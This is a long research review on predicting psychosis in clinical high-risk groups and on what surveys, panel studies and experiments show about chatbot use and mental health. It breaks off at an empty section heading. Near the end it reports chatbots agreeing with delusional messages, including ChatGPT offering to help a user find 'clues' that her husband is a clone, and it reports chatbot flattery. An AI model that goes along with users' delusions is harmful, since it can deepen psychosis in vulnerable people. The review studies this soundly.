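Emil Kraepelin and Eugen Bleuler, who defined schizophrenia, noticed more than a century ago that their patients had often withdrawn from others and behaved oddly well before they became psychotic, as *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* recounts. Later researchers asked patients after a first episode what had changed beforehand, and Alison Yung and Patrick McGorry brought these accounts together in 1996. *Patterns of symptoms before a diagnosis of first episode psychosis* used their work to sort the complaints in British general practice records from the five years before a diagnosis. These included depression, anxiety, tiredness, social withdrawal, poor concentration and drug use, most of which are too common to show in advance who will become psychotic.

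According to *Bridging the phenomenological gap between predictive basic-symptoms and attenuated positive symptoms*, symptoms more specific to psychosis tend to appear late in the prodrome, after a period of low mood, irritability and withdrawal. A teenager who began confiding in a chatbot during that period would look no different from other unhappy teenagers.

In the early 1990s, Yung and her colleagues at a Melbourne clinic wrote criteria that a clinician could apply before knowing how things would turn out. A person can meet them in any of three ways:

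- Attenuated psychotic symptoms resemble delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech, but they are milder and come and go, and the person can still doubt them. Someone might suspect that a chatbot is sending coded hints, yet accept a friend's assurance that it isn't.
- Brief limited intermittent psychotic symptoms are full delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking that last less than seven days and clear up without treatment.
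- Genetic risk and deterioration means having a parent, sibling or child with psychosis, or having schizotypal personality disorder (a lasting pattern of odd beliefs and discomfort with other people), together with a marked decline in daily functioning.

About 85% of people at clinical high risk qualify through attenuated symptoms. Some clinics also look for "basic symptoms", which are subtle disturbances of thinking, perception or speech that the person notices and finds abnormal.

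Clinicians use one of two interviews, each of which takes a highly trained professional several hours. The Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes concentrates on unusual thoughts, suspiciousness, grandiosity, odd perceptions and disorganised communication. The Melbourne group's Comprehensive Assessment of At-Risk Mental States also covers concentration, emotions, behaviour, physical changes and general mental health. Neither has a heading for technology use. A belief that a chatbot is sending hints would count as an unusual thought, but chatting for five hours a night would affect the assessment only through any withdrawal or falling grades that came with it.

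### How many become psychotic

*Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (2021), by Gonzalo Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 130 studies covering 9,222 people with an average age of 20. The researchers calculated the share who became psychotic both by counting cases at each follow-up and by using survival curves, which include each person for as long as they stayed in the study.

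| Time since assessment | Cases counted at follow-up | Survival curves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% | 8% |
| 1 year | 15% | 14% |
| 2 years | 19% | 20% |
| 3 years | 25% | 27% |
| 4 years | 27% | 29% |
| 10 years | not estimated | 35% |

The ten-year figure is the least certain because it is based on only 114 people. The rate of new cases did not level off until the fourth year, so a study that stops after one year misses a large share of them.

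The share of high-risk patients who become psychotic varies widely between studies and has fallen over time. At some early clinics, about 40% of patients became psychotic within a year. In a more recent group of 685 people, *A Tale of Three Spectra* reports that 10% did so within two years. The usual explanations, given in *Borderline Personality Pathology in an At Risk Mental State Sample*, are that clinics now see people earlier and treat them better, or that they now see many people who were never going to become psychotic.

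Most people at high risk do not become psychotic during the years that researchers follow them. One reason is that their symptoms often pass. *Detection of psychosis risk* describes a small Spanish group in which only 14 of 30 people still met the high-risk criteria after six months, and one had become psychotic. In Singapore, Chan, Abdin and colleagues (2019) followed 255 adolescents and young adults who were receiving care (*Two-Year Clinical and Functional Outcomes of an Asian Cohort at Ultra-High Risk*). After two years, 16.9% had become psychotic, 14.5% still had at-risk symptoms, 7.5% had developed a different mental disorder, and 38.4% had recovered and left the service. Treatment may have prevented psychosis in some of them, though trials differ on how much it helps.

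Longer studies show a similar split. *Course of clinical high-risk of psychosis* (Schultze-Lutter, 2026) followed 246 patients of an early detection clinic for a median of four and a half years. Of the 194 who met the high-risk criteria at the start, 78 became psychotic. Among the other 116, 72% no longer met the criteria at follow-up. If these patients had been heavy chatbot users, most of those who did not become psychotic would still have improved, and some would probably have credited the chatbot.

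### What the interviews can and cannot tell

In a 2015 meta-analysis, the psychiatrist Paolo Fusar-Poli and colleagues estimated that the interviews had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 47%, figures that *Preventive Treatments for Psychosis* repeats. *Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments* (Oliver, Arribas and colleagues, 2022), an update by the same group, pooled 20 samples with 4,819 people and estimated a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58% over an average of 34 months.

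Of 1,000 people who come to such a clinic, about 98 will become psychotic, at the rate Oliver and colleagues found. The clinicians' interview will flag 91 of the 98, along with about 379 of the 902 who will stay well. Only about 19% of the people it flags will therefore become psychotic, so most of them don't need the high-risk label. Little more than 1% of those it does not flag will become psychotic, so a clinician can be fairly confident about sending them home.

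That calculation starts from a group in which one person in ten will become psychotic, a risk that was present before the interview. In *The Dark Side of the Moon*, Fusar-Poli, Schultze-Lutter and colleagues (2015) pooled 11 studies with 2,519 people to measure the risk among everyone sent for assessment, whatever their interview result.

| Group | Risk of psychosis over about three years |
|---|---|
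| General population | 0.1% |
| Everyone referred for assessment | 15% |
| Referred, and meets the criteria | 26% |
| Referred, and does not meet them | 1.6% |

Referral is therefore associated with a 150-fold higher risk, and a positive interview less than doubles that. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* uses a higher figure for the general population, 0.43%, but the difference is still 35-fold. Before the interview, a relative, teacher or doctor has usually noticed that something is wrong, and those judgements provide much of the information about risk.

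Rates of psychosis differ widely between clinics that recruit differently. In a German study, doctors referred only patients whose diagnosis puzzled them, and 49% became psychotic over almost ten years. A Singapore study recruited through the armed forces, social media and internet gaming shops, and about 3% became psychotic in just over 30 months. The longer follow-up explains only part of that gap. Across the 11 studies, the people assessed were at lower risk when there was more publicity and more people referred themselves.

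An AI company that invited its heaviest users to an assessment would be recruiting as was done in Singapore. Even if the interview were as accurate as Oliver and colleagues found, a positive result would indicate a much lower risk of psychosis for these users than for patients referred by a psychiatrist. Referral patterns could also mislead researchers who compare light and heavy users within a high-risk clinic. If news stories about "AI psychosis" lead parents to bring in children because they chat all night, the clinic will see many heavy users who are mostly well, and heavy use will seem harmless or even protective.

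### A risk calculator, step by step

Some people at high risk of psychosis are much more likely to develop it than others. In 2016 Tyrone Cannon and colleagues published a calculator that estimates each person's risk. They built it using data from 596 people in the second phase of the North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study, a large cohort of people at clinical high risk.

The researchers chose predictors that earlier research supported and that a clinic could measure in an ordinary visit. They recorded these for every participant at the start, followed the participants for up to two years, and noted when anyone became psychotic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each predictor was associated with faster transition to psychosis when the others stayed the same. A clinician can enter a new patient's scores into the resulting calculator, which estimates the probability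 that the patient will become psychotic within a given period, such as two years.

The overall two-year risk of psychosis was 16%. It was higher for younger people and for those with more unusual thoughts and suspiciousness, a steeper decline in social life, slower mental processing, and poorer verbal learning and memory. *Prediction and Prevention in the Clinical High-Risk for Psychosis Paradigm* reports that the model also included stressful life events and past trauma, but *Progression from being at-risk to psychosis* does not list either among the predictors that contributed.

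The calculator's concordance index, a measure of how well it ranked people by risk, was 0.71. This means that in about 71% of pairs in which one participant became psychotic before the other, the calculator had given the higher risk to the one who became psychotic first. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. The index does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are correct, since doubling everyone's risk would leave the ranking, and so the score, unchanged.

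Models usually perform best on the people they were built from, so the calculator needed testing on others. In its first outside test, on another American group, it scored 0.79 on a similar scale, slightly better than in the original cohort. Other researchers have since tried it in a European cohort and in Shanghai. In *Validating the Predictive Accuracy of the NAPLS-2 Psychosis Risk Calculator*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) identified 300 people at high risk in Shanghai, but only 228 completed the mental tests that the calculator partly relies on. This limits the calculator's practical use, probably most for the people who are most unwell.

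All of these tests used people who had already met the high-risk criteria. None shows that the calculator would work on the general public.

### Markers, causes and what prediction needs

Some of the calculator's inputs can't be causes in any useful sense. Age is a fixed marker. Unusual thoughts and suspiciousness are probably mild forms of the illness itself, and Oliver and colleagues describe symptoms as by-products of genes and environment, not as the cause of psychosis. Slow processing and poor verbal memory may reflect a long-standing vulnerability. Stressful events and trauma are better candidates for causes, though an illness that has already begun can also bring stress, for example when someone loses a job or a friend because of it. Declining social life could be a cause or an effect, since psychosis makes people withdraw and isolation may make psychosis worse.

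Like any marker, the calculator can predict illness even if these questions are unanswered, as long as people with a given set of scores keep falling ill at about the same rate. But training someone's verbal memory would lower their calculated risk whether or not it lowered their actual risk.

Researchers could add hours of chatbot use to the model and see whether the concordance index rises. Even if it didn't, chatbots could still be harmful. If long conversations with a flattering chatbot made someone more suspicious, the suspiciousness score would already reflect that harm, and the hours would seem to add nothing to the prediction.

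A real cause can also fail to predict who develops psychosis within a high-risk group. Family history may be an example, since schizophrenia is highly heritable. *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis* (Raballo, Poletti and Preti, 2026) reviews 93 high-risk cohorts, 24 of which reported how many members had a parent, sibling or other first-degree relative with psychosis. Cohorts with more such members did not have higher rates of transition to psychosis. In the eight cohorts that also counted more distant relatives, those with a higher share of members with affected relatives tended to have lower transition rates. This evidence is weak because it compares whole cohorts rather than individuals.

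Family history can help someone qualify as high-risk, so people with affected relatives may enter these cohorts with milder symptoms than other participants. Heavy chatbot use could have the same effect if it became a reason for referral. If heavy users in a high-risk cohort did no worse than others, that would therefore be poor evidence that chatbots are safe.

### Most future patients never reach a high-risk clinic

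An interview for psychosis risk catches 93% of the future patients who take it, but few of the people who become psychotic are identified as high-risk beforehand. In *Sensitivity of the clinical high-risk and familial high-risk approaches for psychotic disorders*, Talukder, Kougianou and colleagues (2025) gave a pooled estimate of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 15%. Olesya Ajnakina and colleagues reported in 2017 that only a small proportion of first-episode patients in a large British service had come through a high-risk clinic.

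The share was 13.7% in Melbourne, where the approach began, 5.2% in the London boroughs of Lambeth and Southwark, and 1.2% in neighbouring Croydon and Lewisham. Talukder and colleagues suggest that outreach, waiting times and migration in and out of the area may explain the differences. They rated most of these studies at high risk of bias, so the exact numbers matter less than how low they all are.

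Poor access can't be the whole explanation. One British team applied the high-risk criteria to a general population sample at 18 and followed it to 24, so nobody had to seek help first. Only 14.3% of those who became psychotic had met the criteria at 18. Some of the others probably had no prodromal symptoms yet, so a single assessment at that age couldn't have detected them.

Identifying people at risk by whether a parent has a psychotic disorder does no better, finding 6.5% of cases. Broader groups include more of the cases. In Finland, up to half of all psychotic disorders arose in people who had attended child and adolescent psychiatric services before 18, but such a group also contains many more people who will stay well.

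High-risk cohorts cover only the small minority of patients who sought or received help early. They will seldom include someone who becomes manic within a few weeks, or who confides in a chatbot instead of a doctor. If chatbots mostly affect people who never reach a high-risk clinic, even an excellent cohort study could miss the effect.

### The dispute over "risk" and "transition"

In 2017 the psychiatrists Jim van Os and Sinan Guloksuz criticized the high-risk approach, arguing that most people in high-risk clinics have anxiety, depression or drug problems along with some psychotic experiences. In their view, dividing people into "at risk" or not, and "transitioned" or not, imposes sharp lines on experiences that vary by degree. They also argued that transition rates depend heavily on how clinics recruit, and that services for all young people with mental health problems would do more good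 than clinics for a single rare outcome.

Much of the evidence supports the critics, including the fall in transition rates, the effect of recruitment and the 6.7% coverage. Defenders of the approach reply that the criteria still distinguish between people who seem similar in other respects. *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* (Raballo, Preti and Poletti, 2026) pooled 14 studies of people who had sought help, only some of whom met the criteria. About 14.7% of those who met them became psychotic, compared with 1.6% of those who didn't, a relative risk of 9.8. Recruitment alone can't explain this difference, because both groups came through the same services.

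The relative risk is less consistent across studies than Raballo and colleagues suggest when they call it remarkably consistent. Its confidence interval runs from 4.5 to about 21, and the studies differed substantially. The interview also has a built-in advantage in predicting psychosis because it rates mild versions of the symptoms that define the outcome. Predicting full delusions from half-formed ones is easier than predicting them from something outside the illness, such as hours of chatbot use.

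*Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* accepts that the threshold for transition is arbitrary but cites a North American study in which 27 of 33 people who crossed it were still psychotic a year later. Patients recruited after an ordinary first episode had similar outcomes. Transition therefore usually marks a lasting illness rather than a brief episode. Raballo and colleagues want clinicians to use the high-risk label to decide how closely to follow someone, not as a diagnosis. That would answer part of the critique but would not solve the coverage problem.

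Researchers studying chatbots should heed the critics. A chatbot could make someone's suspicions much worse without causing a transition to psychosis, and a study that recorded only transitions would count that person as unharmed.

### What the newest cohort could show

The largest current cohort belongs to the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme (AMP SCZ), which public bodies, companies and charities set up in 2020. *Sample Ascertainment and Recruitment Sources in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports that teams at 43 sites across five continents have collected data from 2,040 people at clinical high risk and 652 comparison participants. The teams use a single interview that combines the two older ones, so that "high risk" means the same at every site. They follow participants for two years with brain scans, blood tests, speech recordings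 and phone data.

The programme's early papers mostly describe the participants and how they were recruited. Its main aim is better prediction, which depends on follow-up that was still under way in September 2026. Researchers outside the core project have begun to use its data, and *Relationship among Sleep Disturbance, Stress, and Suicidal Ideation* draws on 827 of the high-risk participants. Poor sleep and stress are among the most likely shared causes of heavy chatbot use and psychosis, so a cohort that measures both well could help to separate their effects from those of chatbot use.

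An invented example shows why cohort size matters. Suppose a fifth of the participants use chatbots heavily, and 25% of them become psychotic within two years, compared with 15% of the rest. In a cohort of 2,040, 102 heavy users would become psychotic, compared with 61 at the lower rate. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. In a cohort of 255, like the one in Singapore, the numbers would be about 13 and 8, and chance could easily explain the difference.

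People join these cohorts after their symptoms have begun, so researchers cannot learn from them whether chatbot use started those symptoms. By measuring use and symptoms repeatedly, they could see whether use tends to rise before or after symptoms get worse. That would be evidence about whether chatbots aggravate an illness that is already developing, which Østergaard and Sarma both consider possible.

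## Surveys and panel studies of chatbot users

Most studies of high-risk cohorts began too early to include questions about chatbots, so some researchers have instead asked chatbot users about their symptoms. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in questionnaires. They excluded 44 people who failed an attention check and 7 who skipped too many symptom questions. Of the remaining 952, 846 had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT.

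### What the symptom questionnaire measures

Buck and Maheux measured psychosis risk with the Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B), a list of 21 experiences that can precede psychosis. People mark the ones they have had and rate how much each one distresses them, and the ratings add up to a distress score. Buck and Maheux used a provisional cutoff from earlier studies and put everyone who scored 20 or more in an "elevated risk" group, which included 267 people, or 28% of the sample.

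A high score makes it more likely that a clinician would find someone to be at clinical high risk in a full interview, but it does not replace the interview. The label is loose, because nearly everyone in the group will stay free of psychosis for years. At the highest European rate that Di Forti's team reported, 267 people would have about 0.1 first episodes of psychosis a year, and even at ten times that rate they would have about one. Because the score counts distress, it probably also picks up anxious or low people who find a passing odd experience upsetting.

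### More frequent use, but not clearly longer sessions

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot (90% compared with 88%). The average distress score was 13.9 among people who had used one and 13.1 among those who had not. Among users, people at elevated risk differed from others mainly in how often they used chatbots and what they used them for.

| Among people who had used chatbots | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
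|---|---|---|---|
| Used them several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Had used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 (1.25 to 2.32) |
| Started six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
| Saw the chatbot as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |
| Saw it as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 (1.85 to 3.43) |
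| Saw it as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 (1.30 to 2.39) |
| Saw it as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 (1.29 to 5.32) |
| Saw it as a sexual partner | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.92 (0.38 to 2.22) |

The abstract lists sessions of more than 30 minutes among the habits more common in people at elevated risk, but the full results show no clear difference. The interval for session length includes both no difference and a doubling of the odds. The top category began at 30 minutes, so the survey could not distinguish a 40-minute session from a ten-hour one. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the very long sessions that newspapers described.

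People at elevated risk were more likely to use chatbots several times a day (53 of 241, or 22%) than people at low risk (60 of 604, or 10%), but most people at elevated risk did not use them that often. More than half of the very frequent users were at low risk, even under this broad definition of elevated risk, which suggests that a screening programme based on frequent use could raise many false alarms.

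Buck and Maheux also asked why people used chatbots. Distress scores rose with every motive they measured, most strongly with wanting emotional support (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.23 for dating and sexuality, 0.15 for automating tasks and 0.14 for learning. Even the motive with the strongest correlation leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in distress scores unexplained.

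### Delusions about AI, and delusions fed by AI

Buck and Maheux asked participants whether they agreed with 16 statements based on the most common themes of delusions. Some concern AI itself, such as the idea that it tries to control the person's behaviour. Others concern using a chatbot to support a belief about something else. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each statement. About 24% of that group agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, compared with 7% of the low-risk group. In the elevated-risk group, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the low-risk group.

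Not all 16 statements suggest illness. The elevated-risk group most often endorsed the statement that AI is basically an attempt by the powerful to control the world. About 15% of the low-risk group also agreed with it, and a person could hold that view for political reasons. The statements about secret messages and personal harm are much closer to what a psychiatrist would call a delusion, though agreeing with them in a paid online survey doesn't show how firmly a person believes them.

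Agreement with the 16 statements correlated with the PQ-B distress score at 0.40. Part of that correlation arises because both questionnaires include items on suspicion and odd beliefs. Some respondents may also agree with almost anything, which would strengthen every association in the study. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because careless agreement should also have raised the elevated-risk group's answers to the question about sexual partners, and it did not.

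Even after those adjustments, a fair number of young adults with paranoid or grandiose ideas appear to be discussing them with chatbots. So how the chatbots reply matters a good deal, but Buck and Maheux did not collect the conversations.

### Why the survey fits every explanation

Someone who has begun to suspect hidden messages will probably ask a chatbot about them often, so the figures above are what we would expect if heavy use is an early symptom. Frequent users would also have higher distress scores if a flattering chatbot had caused the suspicion or worsened a mild suspicion they already had. And a lonely student who sleeps badly might both treat a chatbot as a friend and report many distressing experiences, without either affecting the other.

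The analysis can't separate these possibilities, because Buck and Maheux calculated the odds ratios from the raw counts, without adjusting for loneliness, sleep or drug use, and surveyed each person only once. They say that the influence could run in either direction or that a third factor could explain the association. The similar rates of ever having used a chatbot are evidence against the idea that merely trying one brings on symptoms, but few people have proposed that.

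### Daily use and depression

Surveys of depression are much larger, and they are relevant because low mood is common early in a prodrome. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI every day and 5.3% several times a day. Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, and the association was stronger among younger adults. The researchers call the increase in symptoms modest.

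How often people use chatbots may be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that depressive symptoms were associated with what students used generative AI for but not with how often they used it, after adjustment for other factors. Students who searched for information or translated text had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who chatted for companionship or used it for writing help or programming had slightly more. The coefficients for writing help and programming were larger than the one for companionship. Adding eight purposes to the statistical model raised the share of variation in symptoms it explained from 3.8% to 5.9%.

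The programming result makes it hard to treat these findings as proof that companionship is the harmful use. An equally good explanation is that students under academic pressure use AI for coursework and feel worse because of the pressure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, and using it for learning with less. In that study, using AI for emotional support was associated with loneliness only among men. A chatbot is unlikely to make only men lonely, so the pattern probably depends partly on who turns to one and why.

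Researchers also disagree about whether to measure how often people use AI or how dependent they are on it, meaning whether they feel they are losing control or can't manage without it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* warns against treating the two as equivalent, because frequent use may just be productive study. A student who uses AI only twice a week can also feel lost without it.

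### Asking the same people twice

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether earlier distress predicts later use or the other way round. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, gave paper questionnaires to 5,057 Chinese schoolchildren in the spring term of 2022 and surveyed 3,843 of them again that autumn. Their average age was 13. The questionnaires included standard measures of depression and anxiety, and five questions about dependence on AI that the researchers had adapted from a smartphone addiction scale.

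Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which is really two equations estimated together:

later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier depression + error

later depression = c × earlier depression + d × earlier dependence + error

The terms a and c measure how stable people's scores are over time. The "cross-lagged" terms b and d measure, respectively, whether depressed children later become more dependent than equally dependent but happier classmates, and whether dependent children later become more depressed than equally depressed but less dependent classmates. Huang and colleagues estimated b at 0.104 and d at 0.018. Among children with the same dependence score in spring, those who were more depressed by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn. Earlier dependence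 did not clearly predict later depression. The results for anxiety were similar, at 0.078 and 0.018.

Depressed and anxious children were more likely to report using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone, and those motives predicted later dependence. These findings support the view that distress leads to heavy use. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary for now.

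The data don't fully support that conclusion. The reported significance level for the reverse path implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.045, which includes values that Huang and colleagues would classify as a small effect. One of the dependence questions asks whether the child feels anxious and upset without AI, so an anxious child may score higher for reasons that have little to do with AI. The study also took place in 2022, when "AI" for a Chinese 13-year-old mostly meant voice assistants. The paper's definition of AI lists ChatGPT as an example, but no child in the spring wave could have used it.

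### How the method can mislead

*Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* explains a deeper weakness of the cross-lagged model, which mixes comparisons between people with comparisons within a person. The between-person comparison shows whether people who are generally more distressed are also generally heavier users. The within-person comparison shows whether someone who becomes more distressed than usual then uses AI more than usual. Only the within-person comparison comes close to testing what leads to what, and the two can give opposite results.

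Unequal measurement error can produce misleading results in a cross-lagged model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lasting trait such as loneliness causes both distress and chatbot use, and neither affects the other. Suppose too that the distress questionnaire measures the trait well, so scores in the two waves correlate at 0.8, while the questions about use measure it poorly, so answers correlate at only 0.2. Distress and use would then correlate at 0.4, both within and across waves. From these correlations, a cross-lagged model estimates the path from earlier distress to later use at 0.38 and the path from earlier use to later distress at 0.10. Distress appears about four times as influential as use, although neither has any effect on the other.

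The variable that is more stable and better measured tends to look like the cause. Two waves of data are not enough to tell whether this happened in Huang and colleagues' study.

With more waves, researchers can use a random-intercept model to estimate each person's usual level and study only the departures from it. The model has critics, and its estimates can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four waves. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, shows why something like it is needed. The first cross-lagged model did not fit the data well enough, and the fit improved once the researchers linked each measure in the first wave directly to the same measure in the third. One would expect this if students differ in lasting ways that links between consecutive surveys cannot capture.

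### Panels that disagree

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people with an average age of 40 answered at least one of four surveys, four months apart, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

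People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes at the next, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings. Contrary to those findings, people whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse was no longer true.

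Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that the effect of chatbots on loneliness was the more surprising and important result. It is also the less certain one, because it depends on one question and the analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to one specific test in advance. The effect could still be real, because a feeling of isolation may change within four months even if a person's wider sense of connection does not.

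Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which could cause both a weaker sense of connection and heavier chatbot use. A break-up tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but it did not lead them to use chatbots more. Break-ups were therefore not a shared cause, at least in this group, though poor sleep and long-standing loneliness still could be.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Each additional standard deviation of intensity of use at the start was associated with about twice the odds of still using the service at follow-up. Earlier use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and use at follow-up. It did so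 only indirectly, because early heavy users tended to stay heavy users, and continuing heavy users felt slightly worse. These indirect effects were 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation.

The paper's subtitle attributes the lower well-being to less human contact. Heavy users did spend less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. But Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of the three is an assumption. A person who had become depressed might see fewer friends and use the chatbot more as a result. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that in one-off surveys, a statistical path through an intermediate step does not establish that the step came first.

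Across the panel studies, distress tends to come before more chatbot use. Findings differ on whether use makes distress worse, which could be explained by differences in participants' age, the technology studied or the outcome measured. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* concludes that symptoms precede AI use more consistently than the reverse, but it cites only Huang and colleagues' study for this, so the evidence is thinner than the wording suggests.

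The survey evidence concerns depression, anxiety, loneliness or well-being, and none of these three panels measured psychotic or manic symptoms. Their timing would also make mania hard to detect, since an episode can build up over days and end within a few months, and a survey every four months could miss it altogether. People who become seriously ill are also among the least likely to fill in the next questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, and only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants answered all four surveys.

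Weekly surveys could catch such short episodes, and Buck and Maheux recommend combining self-reports with data from people's devices.

### Most young people tell nobody

Chatbot use can help as a warning sign only if someone notices it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative group of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people nationwide. Among those who had done so, 63.3%, or about 5.2 million nationwide, had told nobody about it.

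The share seeking such advice had risen from 13.1% in an earlier survey, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a release from RAND, which ran both surveys. The growth seems to have come from occasional users. Psychiatric News Alert's *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that 66% of advice-seekers in the earlier survey, held in February and March 2025, asked for advice at least monthly. By November the figure was 42.8%, so the share of all young people who asked at least monthly hardly changed, at 8% to 9%.

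About 92% of the users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND's researchers suspect that chatbots' flattery explains some of that. Satisfaction is also poor evidence of safety, since a person with a growing delusion might be pleased with a chatbot that agreed with it.

Doctors may be better placed to learn about patients' chatbot use than patients' secrecy suggests. Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.9 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, so many of these chatbot users already see someone who could ask about it. They may not mention it themselves, however. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that of 42 first-year psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health and were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist. Half of the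 42 had already finished treatment, some perhaps before they ever tried a chatbot, so the true rate of concealment is probably lower.

Users who don't tell anyone about a chatbot's advice aren't necessarily hiding how much they use it. A parent who has never heard about the conversations may still notice a light on at three in the morning, but McBain and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had noticed the habit.

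## Experiments on chatbots and on their users

Surveys cannot show whether a chatbot's replies make a suspicious person more suspicious. Experimenters can get closer, because they choose the messages a chatbot receives or decide at random who uses one and how. Their results are the best argument against treating heavy use as only a warning sign. Many chatbots have agreed with delusional messages instead of gently doubting them and suggesting a doctor, and that agreement could make a psychosis worse.

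Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 articles on these harms. Only seven dealt with psychosis, and only one of those tested how chatbots respond.

### Single messages, rated by clinicians

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send to ChatGPT. The messages covered the five symptom areas of the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes, one of the two interviews that high-risk clinics use. They paired each message with a control of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. The Washington Times (2026) describes one pair in which one woman suspects that her husband is a clone and a second wants to confront hers about an affair. ChatGPT offered to "help you spot the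 clues" to the first woman and responded to the second with ordinary sympathy.

Over two days in August 2025, the researchers sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, in separate sessions. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them. When their ratings differed by one level, the researchers used the more lenient one.

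| ChatGPT version | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control messages (95% interval) | Poor replies to psychotic messages if 5% of control replies were poor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 (4.2 to 21.0) | 32% |
| GPT-4o (earlier paid default) | 14.2 (6.1 to 37.2) | 43% |
| Free version | 43.4 (18.4 to 112.8) | 70% |

The 5% in the last column is a made-up figure to show what the odds ratios mean. Newspapers reported that the free version was 43 times more likely to answer psychotic messages badly, but a rise from 5% to 70% makes a bad answer 14 times as likely. In an analysis that pooled the three versions, the odds ratio was 25.8 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically, and that the only meaningful gap was between the free version and paid GPT-5 (Dolan, 2026,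 *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*).

The clinicians could see the messages, so they knew which ones were supposed to come from a psychotic user and may have judged the replies to those more strictly. A question about an affair is also easier to answer than one about a clone, so the odds ratios partly measure how hard the psychotic messages were to answer. They do not show how often real users receive harmful replies. Jutla thinks the test may understate the problem, because chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations than in single exchanges.

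The versions tested were already out of date when the paper came out in March 2026, as OpenAI had released at least two more by then, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). In an exploratory analysis, the team found that grandiose or disorganised messages drew worse replies than messages expressing delusions. This finding is worth testing again on newer models because it bears on mania.

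### Thirty days of worsening messages

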